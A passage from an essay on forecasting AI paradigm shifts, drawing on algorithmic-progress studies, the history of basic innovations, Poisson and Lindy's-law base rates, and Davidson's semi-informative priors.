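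Greenblatt estimated a roughly 10% chance that a big breakthrough would take AI from well below "very powerful" to that level within about a month. Greenblatt gave a roughly 40% chance to a more gradual scenario, in which very powerful AI arrives when a shift from the previous year has made progress substantially faster. These are personal estimates, and Greenblatt was quite unsure of the second. They suggest that Greenblatt takes the possibility of a sudden breakthrough seriously, despite calling the last one continuous.

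The index mostly supports describing reasoning models as continuous progress. In September 2024, o1-preview scored 135.8. Six weeks later, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, scored 134.3, a difference well within the margin of error. Reasoning models took a clear lead only in December, when the full o1 scored 142.7 and the best non-reasoning model was at 135.2. On METR's tasks, the time horizon rose from 22 minutes to 39 with the full o1, and to 91 with o3 in April 2025.

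The exam scores and FrontierMath look much less continuous. An average over many tests is smoother than its parts, because different abilities jump at different times. A capability threshold usually concerns one ability, such as hacking, so a jump that barely shows in the average can still surprise a planner. Progress that looked gradual inside OpenAI could also look sudden to outsiders, most of whom saw only the release.

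### How much progress comes from a few ideas?

Reasoning models are only one case, and a longer history of inventions would show whether such large effects are common. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to divide the progress from 2012 to 2023 among individual inventions, measuring each by how much computing power it saved. A new method that reaches the same quality of text prediction with a tenth of the computing power counts as a tenfold gain.

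An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), estimated a total gain of about 22,000 times over the period, including a sevenfold gain from the transformer. Because gains multiply, researchers compare them by their logarithms, which makes the transformer's share about 20%. Most of the progress seemed to come from many smaller improvements.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for those smaller improvements and couldn't find enough of them. They trained small transformers with and without various later refinements, such as better ways to mark word positions. Most refinements saved less than half the computing power, and the combined gain was under tenfold. The refinements also overlapped. Their separate gains over an older recurrent network multiply to 21.7-fold, but a model with all of them achieved a 7.9-fold gain.

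The missing progress depended on scale. When the researchers trained transformers and recurrent networks of increasing size, the transformer's advantage grew from about 8 times at a modest level of quality to 29 times at a higher one. Extending the curves gave an advantage of about 77 times for the training budgets of 2017 and several hundred times for those of 2023.

| Source of the gain | Estimated gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total, by logarithm |
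|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. The researchers extrapolated very far, since their largest transformer had only 29 million weights. Their total of 3,360 times is also well short of the earlier 22,000, and better data may explain part of the difference. But the two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied their most important assumption, how differently the two designs scale, by 25% in either direction. They conclude that progress is "more punctuated" than smooth trends suggest.

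A smooth trend may not mean that ideas arrive steadily. The compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year. If one invention's advantage grows with compute, it will look like steady progress in methods for years, even if nobody has another important idea. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the same series of ever larger transformers has a measured improvement of 63% a year when compared with recurrent networks, and none when compared with ordinary transformers of the same size.

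Important inventions are hard to recognise when their benefits depend on scale. An idea that saves little compute in a small experiment may save much more in a large one, and researchers without a large budget may never discover this. Reasoning models could be an example, since their training depends on a good pretrained model.

Gundlach and colleagues left reasoning models out of their study, but they cite an estimate that these models gained about as much as they would have from ten times more pretraining, though each answer costs much more. That is far less than the transformer's 352-fold gain. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the transformer figure reflects six years of growing budgets, while the estimate for reasoning models dates from about a year after o1. Gundlach and colleagues think the gains from reinforcement learning may also depend on scale, in which case the estimate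 could rise.

### A jump in hacking ability without a known new idea

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. The company said the model was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked this claim against the public evidence.

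Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index. Most test whether a model can exploit a known flaw, for example by writing code that takes control of a program. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws on record at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so people were also searching much harder. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

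No new training method is publicly known to have caused the jump, and Epoch AI's review does not name one. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, described the model as a step up when cyber capabilities were already improving rapidly. *Claude Mythos #3*, a commentary on the release, attributes much of the gain to the model's size. It argues that the model did not break the trend after accounting for the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to build larger models, though it calls that ability effectively a trend break in itself. Anthropic may have used a method that it hasn't disclosed, as OpenAI did before o1.

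Seven months is close to the nine months that reasoning models initially added on the general index. A planner who watched only for new paradigms could therefore have missed a jump almost as large in an ability that safety frameworks are meant to track.

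## Do inventions arrive at a regular rate?

A forecaster who cannot say what the next invention will be can still estimate how many to expect, if earlier ones arrived at a fairly steady average rate. In the same way, the known digits of pi suggest how many sevens to expect among the next thousand. Economists have looked for a steady rate of invention in lists that go back to the eighteenth century. Other researchers have measured how often a single invention made performance jump, which matters to a planner as much as the number of inventions.

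### Random dates and steady counts

The simplest model of such arrivals is the Poisson process, in which events happen independently of each other at a fixed average rate. Suppose the rate is r events a year, and divide a period of t years into n very short slices. Each slice has a chance of about rt/n of containing an event, so the chance that every slice is empty is (1 − rt/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. It follows that:

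chance of at least one event in t years = 1 − e^(−rt)

Radioactive decay fits this model very well. If a Geiger counter beside a weakly radioactive rock clicks once a second on average, nobody can predict when the next click will come. It has a 63% chance of coming within a second and a 5% chance of taking more than three. Yet the number of clicks in an hour will almost always be within a few per cent of 3,600.

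If inventions of a certain size arrive at a rate of two per decade, r is 0.2, and the chance of at least one is 18% in the next year, 63% in the next five years and 86% in the next ten. The date is still very uncertain, since one wait in ten will be shorter than about six months and one in ten will be longer than eleven years. Under this model, the chance for the coming year is 18% whether the last invention came a month ago or ten years ago.

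A Poisson count typically differs from its average by about the square root of that average, so large counts vary less in proportion to their size. If an hour of clicks averages 3,600, the typical difference is about 60, or less than 2%. If inventions average two per decade, it is about 1.4, or 70%, so a decade with none or with four would be unremarkable.

Real inventions may not fit this model. The average rate might change as the number of researchers grows. One invention might trigger others, or a boom in funding might produce several at once. To detect such clustering, statisticians compare the mean count with the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The two are equal in a Poisson process. A variance above the mean, called overdispersion, is a sign that events cluster.

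The table shows how clustering affects a forecast. Both columns average two inventions per decade, but in the right-hand column half the decades have a rate of one and half have a rate of three.

| Inventions in a decade | Steady rate of two | Rate of one or three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 21% |
| One | 27% | 26% |
| Two | 27% | 20% |
| Three | 18% | 14% |
| Four | 9% | 9% |
| Five or more | 5% | 9% |

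A forecaster who ignores the clustering will have the right average but will underestimate the chance of both empty and crowded decades.

### Two centuries of basic innovations

Economists began counting inventions because of a dispute about booms and depressions. In 1939 Joseph Schumpeter argued that innovation drives business cycles. Gerhard Mensch and others later claimed that basic innovations, which create new industries, come in clusters about fifty years apart. Mensch argued that firms neglect radical ideas while their existing products are profitable and turn to them only when a depression leaves no alternative.

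Many early tests of this claim used the wrong comparison. The economist Gerald Silverberg (2003) explains in *Long Waves* that arrivals with no clustering follow a Poisson process, and that random arrivals often look bunched. Some researchers instead used tests designed for normally distributed data. Others divided history into periods they already believed were waves, which could pick out stretches that were busy or quiet by chance.

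Silverberg and Bart Verspagen ran a better test in *Breaking the waves* (2003). They merged two lists of basic innovations, counted each innovation once, and used the earlier date where the lists disagreed. The resulting series runs from 1764 to 1976 and has between zero and eight innovations a year (de Groot and Franses, *Cycles in basic innovations*, 2005).

Silverberg and Verspagen fitted this series with a Poisson model whose rate could change smoothly over time. They compared it with a model in which the rate also varied at random around the trend, much as in the right-hand column of the table. The second model fitted significantly better, so the innovations did cluster. But they found no evidence that the clusters came at regular intervals or that a busy spell tended to prolong itself. They concluded that people who believed in long waves driven by clusters of innovations had claimed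 more than the statistical evidence supported.

The average rate also rose. Earlier work by Silverberg and a colleague had put the growth at between 0.5% and 1% a year. De Groot and Franses fitted a trend of about 1% a year to the merged list, which takes the rate from roughly 0.3 innovations a year in 1764 to 2.7 in 1976. Growth at that pace adds only about a tenth to the rate over a decade, so random variation in the count would matter much more to a ten-year forecast.

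De Groot and Franses, however, found cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years in the same data. There are good reasons to doubt these cycles. De Groot and Franses tried 66 possible lengths and kept the five that fitted best, which tends to produce patterns even in random data. When they fitted all five together, the 13-year and 34-year cycles were not statistically significant. Their pure Poisson model made no allowance for random bunching, which can therefore look like a cycle. The relationship with the wider economy also reversed. Innovation was low at the bottom of the economy's supposed long wave before 1850, but high at the bottom after 1883. De Groot and Franses thought they had too little data to tell which pattern would continue.

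The lists have weaknesses that no statistical method can remove. Somebody had to decide which innovations were basic, and each one counts equally, however much it changed the economy. A list may include too few innovations from its last years because nobody yet knows which recent ones will matter. The rising trend may also partly reflect better records of later innovations.

The date an innovation is introduced also differs from the date of the idea behind it. Mensch found that inventions were spread more randomly over time than the innovations that brought them to market. Some of the clustering in innovations may therefore come from companies' decisions about when to invest and launch. Such decisions also determined when the public first saw o1.

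### Were the ideas already in the air?

A steady rate would be easier to explain if inventions depended on conditions that many people shared, rather than on a few individuals. The main evidence for this is multiple discovery, in which people working separately have the same idea. For example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the patent office on the same day in 1876. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in their paper *Are Inventions Inevitable?* By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had found 261.

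In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that multiple discoveries suggest a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people work on the problem. Even if a scientist keeps a discovery secret, others may make it again. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives Merton's example of Henry Cavendish, whose findings remained largely unknown after his death until other scientists rediscovered them.

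But a list of successes cannot show how common multiple discovery is. Critics of Ogburn and Thomas also complained, according to INSEAD Knowledge, that their list was imprecise about when two ideas are the same. More fundamentally, Merton pointed out that historians record who solved a problem, but usually not how many others tried and failed. So nobody knows how many scientists it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. A forecaster would need that number to predict when an "inevitable" invention will arrive.

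In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, the writer Brian Potter took about 190 important inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and looked for plausible independent efforts to make each one. For 105, or 55%, someone else had at least described a workable version or seriously tried to build one. For 72, or 38%, more than one inventor succeeded or came close. The overall share changed little over the period.

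The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued that chance could produce high figures like these, even if most inventions were not bound to happen. A Poisson calculation shows how. Suppose that inventors come upon ideas independently and at random, with an average of 0.9 inventors for every possible idea. Then 41% of the ideas would have no inventor, 37% would have one and 23% would have several. Historians can see only the ideas that had at least one inventor, and 38% of those would have several, the same share that Potter found. Multiple inventions could therefore be common even if two in five possible inventions never happen. The calculation probably overstates the share that never happen, because people often stop working on a problem when they hear that someone else has solved it, which hides some multiples.

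Ordinary research has much less overlap. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews several attempts to measure it. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had beaten them to the result of their current project. Assuming they were halfway through on average, Clancy put the risk of being beaten over a whole project at about 2.5%. A study of structural biology, where researchers register their results before publication, found that separate teams had worked on the same protein in 2.9% of cases.

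Clancy then asked what would happen if the original researcher gave up. If somebody else has a 2–3% chance of publishing the idea each year, the chance that nobody does within twenty years is between 54% and 67%. At 10% a year, it falls to 12%. The 10% rate may be closer to the truth for important problems, because they attract more people. In structural biology, the most popular group of related proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical one. Clancy concludes that science has plenty of backup for ideas that are clearly important from the start, but little for those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Potter suspects that the risk of losing ideas of the second kind is small, since the 190 inventions include some whose importance nobody recognised at first, but admits that the evidence for this is weak.

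An idea can arrive late even when many people could have found it. If the chance that another inventor finds it is 10% each year, the median wait is between six and seven years. Multiple discovery therefore supports forecasts of what will be invented much better than forecasts of when.

Inventions may also cluster because one advance can lead to several others. Once people understood electricity, for example, many thought of using it for signals, light and motion. Yet Silverberg and Verspagen found no sign of this effect in their list. One likely reason is that the list covers the whole economy, where bursts in different industries overlap and partly cancel out. A single field such as AI has fewer separate sources of invention, so its bursts may be easier to see.

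### How often does one invention cause a jump?

A count of inventions gives a minor improvement to a battery the same weight as the first nuclear weapon. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked instead for sudden jumps in performance. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) covers 38 historical trends, such as the longest bridge and the fastest crossing of the Atlantic. It measures each jump by how long the old trend would have taken to achieve it. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and one invention added 200 at once, the jump would be worth about a hundred years.

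They found at least one jump of more than ten years in 20 of the 38 trends. Twelve trends had a jump of more than a hundred years that also stood out clearly from a well-defined earlier trend. Only ten events caused these large, clear jumps. These events included the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and nuclear weapons.

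| Measure of large, clear jumps | Average across the trends |
|---|---|
| Jumps per trend per year | 0.001, or one in a thousand years |
| Share of new data points that were such jumps | 1.4%, or one in about 70 |
| Share of all progress that came from them | 14% |

The share of data points is more useful than the yearly figure, which is hard to apply to a modern technology because some of the trends cover thousands of years with few records. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, since AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Another survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, counts 12 of 50 technologies as having shown a big jump. Its rough guess is that closer study would confirm about a third of those as large and clear, or 4 in 50, and it suggests that even this is too many.

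Whether an invention counts as a jump can depend on the trend it is compared with. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was some 400 years early if the trend is steady exponential growth in the size of British warships. But warships had been growing faster and faster, and Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the jump shrinks to between 11 and 13 years if the trend includes this acceleration.

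AI Impacts found no jump worth even ten years of earlier progress in its two AI trends, the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the error rates in the image-recognition contest that AlexNet won. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because ten years is a very long time in AI. A survey with that threshold would have missed both the initial gain from reasoning models and Claude Mythos Preview's jump in hacking, each worth less than a year. AlexNet also had only two years of earlier contest results for comparison.

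Several jumps also began a faster trend, as with reasoning models. In 1986 physicists unexpectedly discovered a material that conducts electricity without resistance at about 30 kelvin, and in 1987 they found one that does so at over 90. The 1987 jump equalled 140 years of progress at the earlier rate of 0.4 kelvin a year, and afterwards the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. The two discoveries also show how one advance can trigger another, since the 1987 material belonged to the family discovered in 1986.

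Some jumps were easier to foresee than others. Grace points out that an unpowered missile has to travel at least several thousand miles an hour to cross an ocean. Rockets were improving faster than aircraft, but they could not set a transatlantic speed record until they had enough range. When they did, in 1957, the time for a weapon to travel between Moscow and New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted that jump. The jump to nuclear weapons could not have been predicted from earlier progress in explosives, which had improved about fourfold per unit of weight in a thousand years. The first atomic bombs were around two thousand times better than the best of those explosives, and physicists had known for only a few years that such a jump was possible.

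A forecaster may therefore do better by watching for thresholds in related trends than by extrapolating from one record. For a model's hacking ability, the related trend to watch might be its reliability on each step of an attack.

In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) studied world records in speedrunning, where players compete to finish a video game as fast as possible. Players improve both by practising and by finding new tricks. Erdil and Sevilla found that improvements in the records follow a power law, a pattern in which multiplying one quantity by ten always multiplies another by the same factor. Their model learns from many games at once, so it can make forecasts for a game with only a few records.

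Over a short period such as a month, the natural forecast is that nobody will beat the current record. Erdil and Sevilla's model was clearly more accurate than this. It also had smaller errors than a moving average of past records with the best settings chosen in hindsight, but that difference could have been luck. They then applied the approach to machine-learning benchmarks, where it again did better than the forecast of no improvement. The year before OpenAI released o1, they concluded that sudden large improvements in machine learning are unlikely but cannot be ruled out.

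### Predictable costs from unpredictable inventions

The price of solar panels has fallen for decades thanks to a long series of inventions that nobody could have listed in advance. Forecasters can still extend the price trend and measure how wrong such forecasts usually are. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured these errors using historical data on 53 technologies. They modelled the logarithm of each technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning it falls by some average amount each year, plus or minus a random shock.

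Forecasts from this model go wrong for two reasons. The shocks of future years add up, and the forecaster can only estimate the average decline from a limited number of past years. In a simplified version, where the shocks in different years are independent, the typical error is:

error in the logarithm of cost = K × √(h + h²/m)

K is the typical size of one year's shock, h is the number of years ahead being forecast, and m is the number of past years used to estimate the decline. Take a technology whose cost falls by about 10% a year, with yearly shocks of about 10% and 20 years of data. The best forecast of its cost in ten years is 37% of today's. The typical error is 0.1 × √15, or 0.39, which gives a range from 25% to 54%. Over twenty years the error rises to 0.63, which is a factor of almost two in either direction.

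Farmer and Lafond tested their version by hindcasting: they made forecasts using only the data available at a past date, then compared them with what happened. They found that the errors for many technologies followed the same distribution after adjusting for each technology's volatility and the length of the forecast. A forecaster can therefore use the record of other technologies to judge how far to trust a new forecast.

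*Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes an earlier comparison of forecasting methods, which reported that the square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, typically grows by 2.5% a year. The error itself therefore grows at an increasing rate as the forecast extends further ahead. The comparison also found that Wright's law, by which costs fall by a fixed percentage with every doubling of total production, did slightly better than extending the trend over time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found only a slight advantage. It also found that the two methods usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount, so their agreement is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

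Trends like these can be predictable because many small contributions average out. Suppose researchers expect 100 points of progress over a decade. If the progress comes from about 100 independent improvements worth one point each, the Poisson model gives a typical error of 10 points. If it comes from about four inventions worth 25 points each, the typical error is 50 points, and there is a 2% chance of no progress at all. Progress would look like a smooth trend only in the first case.

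The problem is worse when inventions differ greatly in size. Silverberg and Verspagen write in *A Percolation Model of Innovation in Complex Technology* that the importance of innovations is highly skewed and seems to follow a power law or a similar distribution. Suppose that inventions ten times as important are ten times as rare. Among 100 inventions, about ten will be at least ten times as important as the smallest, and about one will be at least a hundred times as important. That one could matter as much as the 90 smallest combined, so total progress depends heavily on whether it arrives. The past average is also a poor guide, because the next invention of that size will change it a great deal.

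It is uncertain which case applies to AI. On average, only 14% of progress in the trends AI Impacts studied came from large, clear jumps, even though its researchers had looked for them. But Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gain they could reconstruct in language models to two changes, which would mean that progress in AI depends on a few large inventions.

### What a Popperian would say

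Popper could have accepted all these measurements and still objected that a past rate of invention is a trend and not a law. Silverberg similarly warns about long waves, comparing people who see cycles in economic history to gamblers who see patterns in roulette spins.

The history of particular technologies supports the objection. Egyptian builders raised the record for the tallest structure from about 13 metres to 146.5 in roughly a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Warships were growing at an accelerating rate that, if it had continued, would have made them infinitely large around 1870, but according to Grace, their size changed little for a while.

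Hindcasting is a partial answer. Farmer and Lafond measured how wrong people would have been if they had extended past trends, rather than assuming that trends continue. Any trend that broke during the period they studied would have added to the errors, and they used these errors to set the margins on their forecasts. Popper could rightly object that this still argues from past to future, because it assumes that trends will break about as often and as badly as they did before. But a forecast with such a margin can fail a test, which is what Popper asked of a scientific theory.

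The stronger reply is to state the conditions that the rate depends on, which Popper accused historicists of forgetting. Merton's account of multiple discovery includes some of these conditions: enough existing knowledge and tools, and enough people working on the same problem. A forecast of two major inventions per decade then applies only while the number of researchers, their budgets and the supply of promising leads stay roughly as they are. If any of these changes greatly, the forecaster has a reason to revise the rate before the count of inventions changes.

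The count of inventions changes too slowly to give much warning that their rate has changed. If the true rate doubled from two inventions per decade to four, there would still be a 24% chance that the next ten years would bring two or fewer, and a forecaster who only counted would then see no sign of the change.

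## What base rate do past AI breakthroughs give?

Published estimates of the time until the next paradigm shift in AI range from about a year to more than a decade. Forecasters get these numbers by applying a simple rule to a short list of famous inventions or a general impression of the field, and none has used a systematic count.

### Lindy's law

In 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, made such an estimate in reply to people who conclude that AGI must be a long way off because they think language models will never become AGI. He argued that even if AGI needs a new paradigm, that paradigm could come soon. How soon depends on how big a change is needed. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks AGI may use deep learning but not language models, which suggests a shift about as big as the transformer. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning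 with something else, which might take a shift as big as deep learning itself.

Alexander estimated both waits with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. The transformer was nine years old, so he expected the next shift of that size in about nine years. He dates deep learning to 2010, so by the same reasoning he expected the next shift of that size in about sixteen years.

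The rule follows from the assumption that we are at a random moment in the gap between two shifts. The fraction of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If *a* years have passed so far, the next shift comes within *t* years only if that fraction is at least a/(a + t). Therefore:

chance of a shift within t years = t/(a + t)

Nine years after the transformer, this gives a 25% chance within three years and 50% within nine, with a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years. For a shift as big as deep learning, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. Alexander concluded that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should give that paradigm a 25% chance of arriving in the next three to five years.

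That is the chance of any shift of the right size, but the next one might not solve the problem that keeps language models from reaching AGI. If only half of such shifts would solve it, the chance of getting one that does within three years is roughly half as high.

### Is the next shift due?

In 2022 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth looked at the spacing between earlier shifts instead. He had expected deep learning to follow the pattern of previous waves of AI, with a new paradigm after 10 to 15 years, but the transformer came after about five. By 2022 another five years had passed, so the next shift seemed due based on the two most recent data points. Wentworth did not rely heavily on this, since the transformer's early arrival might have been a fluke and he expected the next shift to be harder. He said he would expect a much longer wait if another year or two passed without one.

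Reasoning models arrived two years later. If they were as big a shift as the transformer, the extrapolation was off by only about two years. Otherwise, the wait has now lasted nine years and Wentworth's warning applies. He did not count image-generating diffusion models as such a shift because they did not open up whole new classes of applications, but he gave no test precise enough to tell whether reasoning models count.

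Silverberg and Verspagen found no regular intervals between basic innovations, which counts against the idea that a shift can be due, or more likely the longer it has been since the last one. In a Poisson process, the chance of a shift stays the same however much time has passed. Under Lindy's law, the chance falls with time. The chance of a shift in the coming year is one in three if the last one was two years ago, and one in ten if it was nine years ago.

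Lindy's law and the Poisson process are easier to reconcile. Suppose that shifts arrive at a fixed average rate, but a forecaster doesn't know the rate and starts by treating every value as equally likely. Each year without a shift makes the high rates less plausible. Averaging the forecast over all the rates, weighted by their current plausibility, gives a probability of exactly t/(a + t). Lindy's law is therefore the Poisson forecast for someone who knows only the date of the last shift. A forecaster who trusts a longer list of past shifts should use all of them.

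### The list matters more than the formula

The table applies both rules to inventions on Alexander's list, taking 2026 as the present. The rate in the Poisson column is the number of shifts divided by the number of years since the starting date.

| What counts as a shift | Years since the last one | Chance of another within three years, Lindy's law | Chance of another within three years, Poisson process |
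|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning only (one since 1967) | 16 | 16% | 5% |
| The transformer only (one since 2010) | 9 | 25% | 17% |
| The transformer and reasoning models (two since 2010) | 2 | 60% | 31% |
| The transformer, training on human feedback and reasoning models (three since 2010) | 2 | 60% | 43% |

With the same list, changing the rule changes the answer by a factor of 1.4 to about 3. Changing the list changes the Lindy figure by a factor of almost 4 and the Poisson figure by a factor of more than 8. A forecaster who reserves "paradigm shift" for inventions like the transformer, as Khoja and Hiscott do, will therefore give a much lower number than one who includes reasoning models, even if they agree on what has happened.

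Even with an agreed list, the count is too small to establish the rate. If three shifts arrived in 16 years, the 90% confidence interval for the average number per 16 years is 0.8 to 7.8. The chance of another within three years could be anywhere from 14% to 77%. With only one shift on the list, the range is 1% to 59%.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of Bengio and colleagues' survey, says that fundamental conceptual breakthroughs are rare and hard to predict because data on them are relatively scarce, and that extrapolating past trends is not an easy way to forecast them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives "unpredictable technical breakthroughs" as one reason AI is so difficult to forecast.

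The wide intervals support this caution, but the counts are still useful. On the longest list, even the low end gives a one-in-seven chance within three years, which is too high for a planner to ignore. On the transformer-only list, the low end is close to zero, so we can't rule out from this count that the transformer was a one-off.

### Two estimates without a list

In November 2025, Greenblatt judged the rate of breakthroughs directly in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which assesses Anthropic's official prediction of "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Greenblatt gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true on time and thought that it would probably require a breakthrough that made progress much faster than the trend. Such breakthroughs seemed to Greenblatt to come "more like every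 10 years than every couple of years", at least in automating software engineering.

Those two rates give very different chances even over a short period. The chance of at least one breakthrough in the 14 months before 2027 was 11% at one per decade and 44% at one every two years. Over three years, the chance at one per decade is 26%, close to Alexander's figure for a shift as big as the transformer.

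Greenblatt, however, was counting only breakthroughs that push progress above the existing trend, and points out that the trend already includes some substantial advances. If AI has improved quickly since 2024 partly because of reasoning models, another invention of that size might be needed just to maintain the pace. That invention would count as a paradigm shift on Alexander's list but not as a trend-breaking advance for Greenblatt. Greenblatt does not name the past breakthroughs behind the estimate, so readers can't check the estimate against them.

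Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, expected a shift much sooner. In July 2025, prices in the market *When will the next paradigm in LLMs (after reasoning) be released?* implied a 75% chance of a release by the end of 2026 and a 5% chance that it would take until 2028 or later. Three shifts since 2010 would suggest about a 25% chance over the same 18 months.

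The wording probably explains much of the difference. The question is "fuzzy", by its own description, and requires a significant advance that is different in some way. Smarter models and larger context windows (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) do not count, but a "near-infinite context window" would. So would "an autonomous agent API", a service that lets programmers use a model that acts on its own. A company could release such a product without any new training method. Manifold decides which answer wins, so traders were partly predicting what its staff would accept as a new paradigm. They could have agreed with Greenblatt that trend-breaking advances come once a decade and still bet as they did.

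### Semi-informative priors

The most detailed work on base rates in AI is about AGI. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year, this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson asked how likely they should think AGI is by the end of 2036.

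Davidson started with a rule that Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It treats each year as a trial and adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). After 64 years without AGI up to 2020, the chance of AGI in the next year was therefore 1/66. The chances of failure in each of the 16 years to 2036 multiply to 65/81, or 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

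This rule is far too optimistic at the start. Applied in 1956, it gives a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance in the first ten. The result also depends on how long a trial is, which is an arbitrary choice. If each trial lasts one month instead of one year, the chance for the first ten years rises to 99%.

Davidson therefore replaced the initial 50% with a much lower figure, the first-trial probability, based on how long comparable projects take. If that probability is 1/N, then after *n* failures:

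chance of success in the next trial = 1/(N + n/v)

Here *v*, the number of "virtual successes", represents how firmly the forecaster holds the initial estimate. An initial estimate of 1/100 falls to 1/200 after 100 failures if *v* is 1, but only to 1/110 if *v* is 10. Davidson preferred values of *v* between 0.5 and 1.

When *v* is 1, the chances for separate years combine into a formula that looks familiar:

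chance of success within t years = t/(N − 1 + n + t)

This is Lindy's law with N − 1 years added to the wait. The added years represent how hard the forecaster thought the problem was before anyone tried. If the first-trial probability is 1/300 and 64 years have passed without success, the chance of success in the next 16 years is 16/379, or about 4%.

To choose the first-trial probability, Davidson used four reference classes:

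- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.** Davidson listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Allowing for the fact that these were all successes, he derived estimates from 1/300 to 1/50. He considered this the most relevant class.
- **Technologies that transformed work and society.** Assuming that there have been two in history, the probability for AGI should be below 1/130.
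- **Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020.** It would be implausible to expect many of these to succeed within ten years, so the probability for any one should be below about 1/100.
- **Famous mathematical conjectures.** An unsolved one had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in a given year. The data were the best of the four, but Davidson thought this class the least relevant.

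Davidson chose a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, which gives a probability of 1.5% to 9% by 2036. He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

The central estimate also depended heavily on how Davidson defined a trial. It rose from 4% to 8% when a trial was a 1% increase in the total years that researchers had worked on AI, and to 15% when trials were based on the computing power used to develop AI. Both quantities were growing quickly, so the next 16 years would contain unusually many trials. Davidson averaged over these versions, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8%, with plausible values from 1% to 18%.

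Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a step-by-step explanation of the method, agrees that the choice of reference classes makes a very large difference and adds that there is too little historical data on first attempts to estimate the first-trial probability directly. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, concluded from the report that a few decades of failure are only weak evidence that AGI won't arrive in the next few decades, whereas thousands of years of failure would have been strong evidence.

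The same formula works for paradigm shifts. Suppose a forecaster in 2017 thought there was a 1/10 chance of another transformer-sized shift in the first year, which implies an even chance of one within nine years. After nine years without one, the chance of one in the next three would be 14%, compared with 25% under plain Lindy's law. The 14% is lower because it takes into account the forecaster's prior reason to think such shifts are difficult.

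Davidson also deliberately excluded evidence about how close researchers are to success and how quickly they are getting there, though he recognised that some people consider this the most important evidence. A forecaster asking about continual learning, for example, would want to know whether recent methods nearly work. The base rate gives forecasters a starting point before they examine this evidence.

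### Is there a suitable reference class?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this way of estimating AI risk. They contrast it with car insurance, where an insurer can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, and using a different set of accidents might change the estimate by about 20%. They argue that no past events are similar enough to human extinction caused by AI to be useful. They accept that the difference is a matter of degree, because there is never one correct reference class and the analyst always has to choose by intuition.

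They were writing about extinction. Paradigm shifts are easier to estimate, since AI has already had several and the next will come from the same field. But the estimates are still far less stable than an insurer's, because changing the list can raise the Poisson figure from 5% to 43%.

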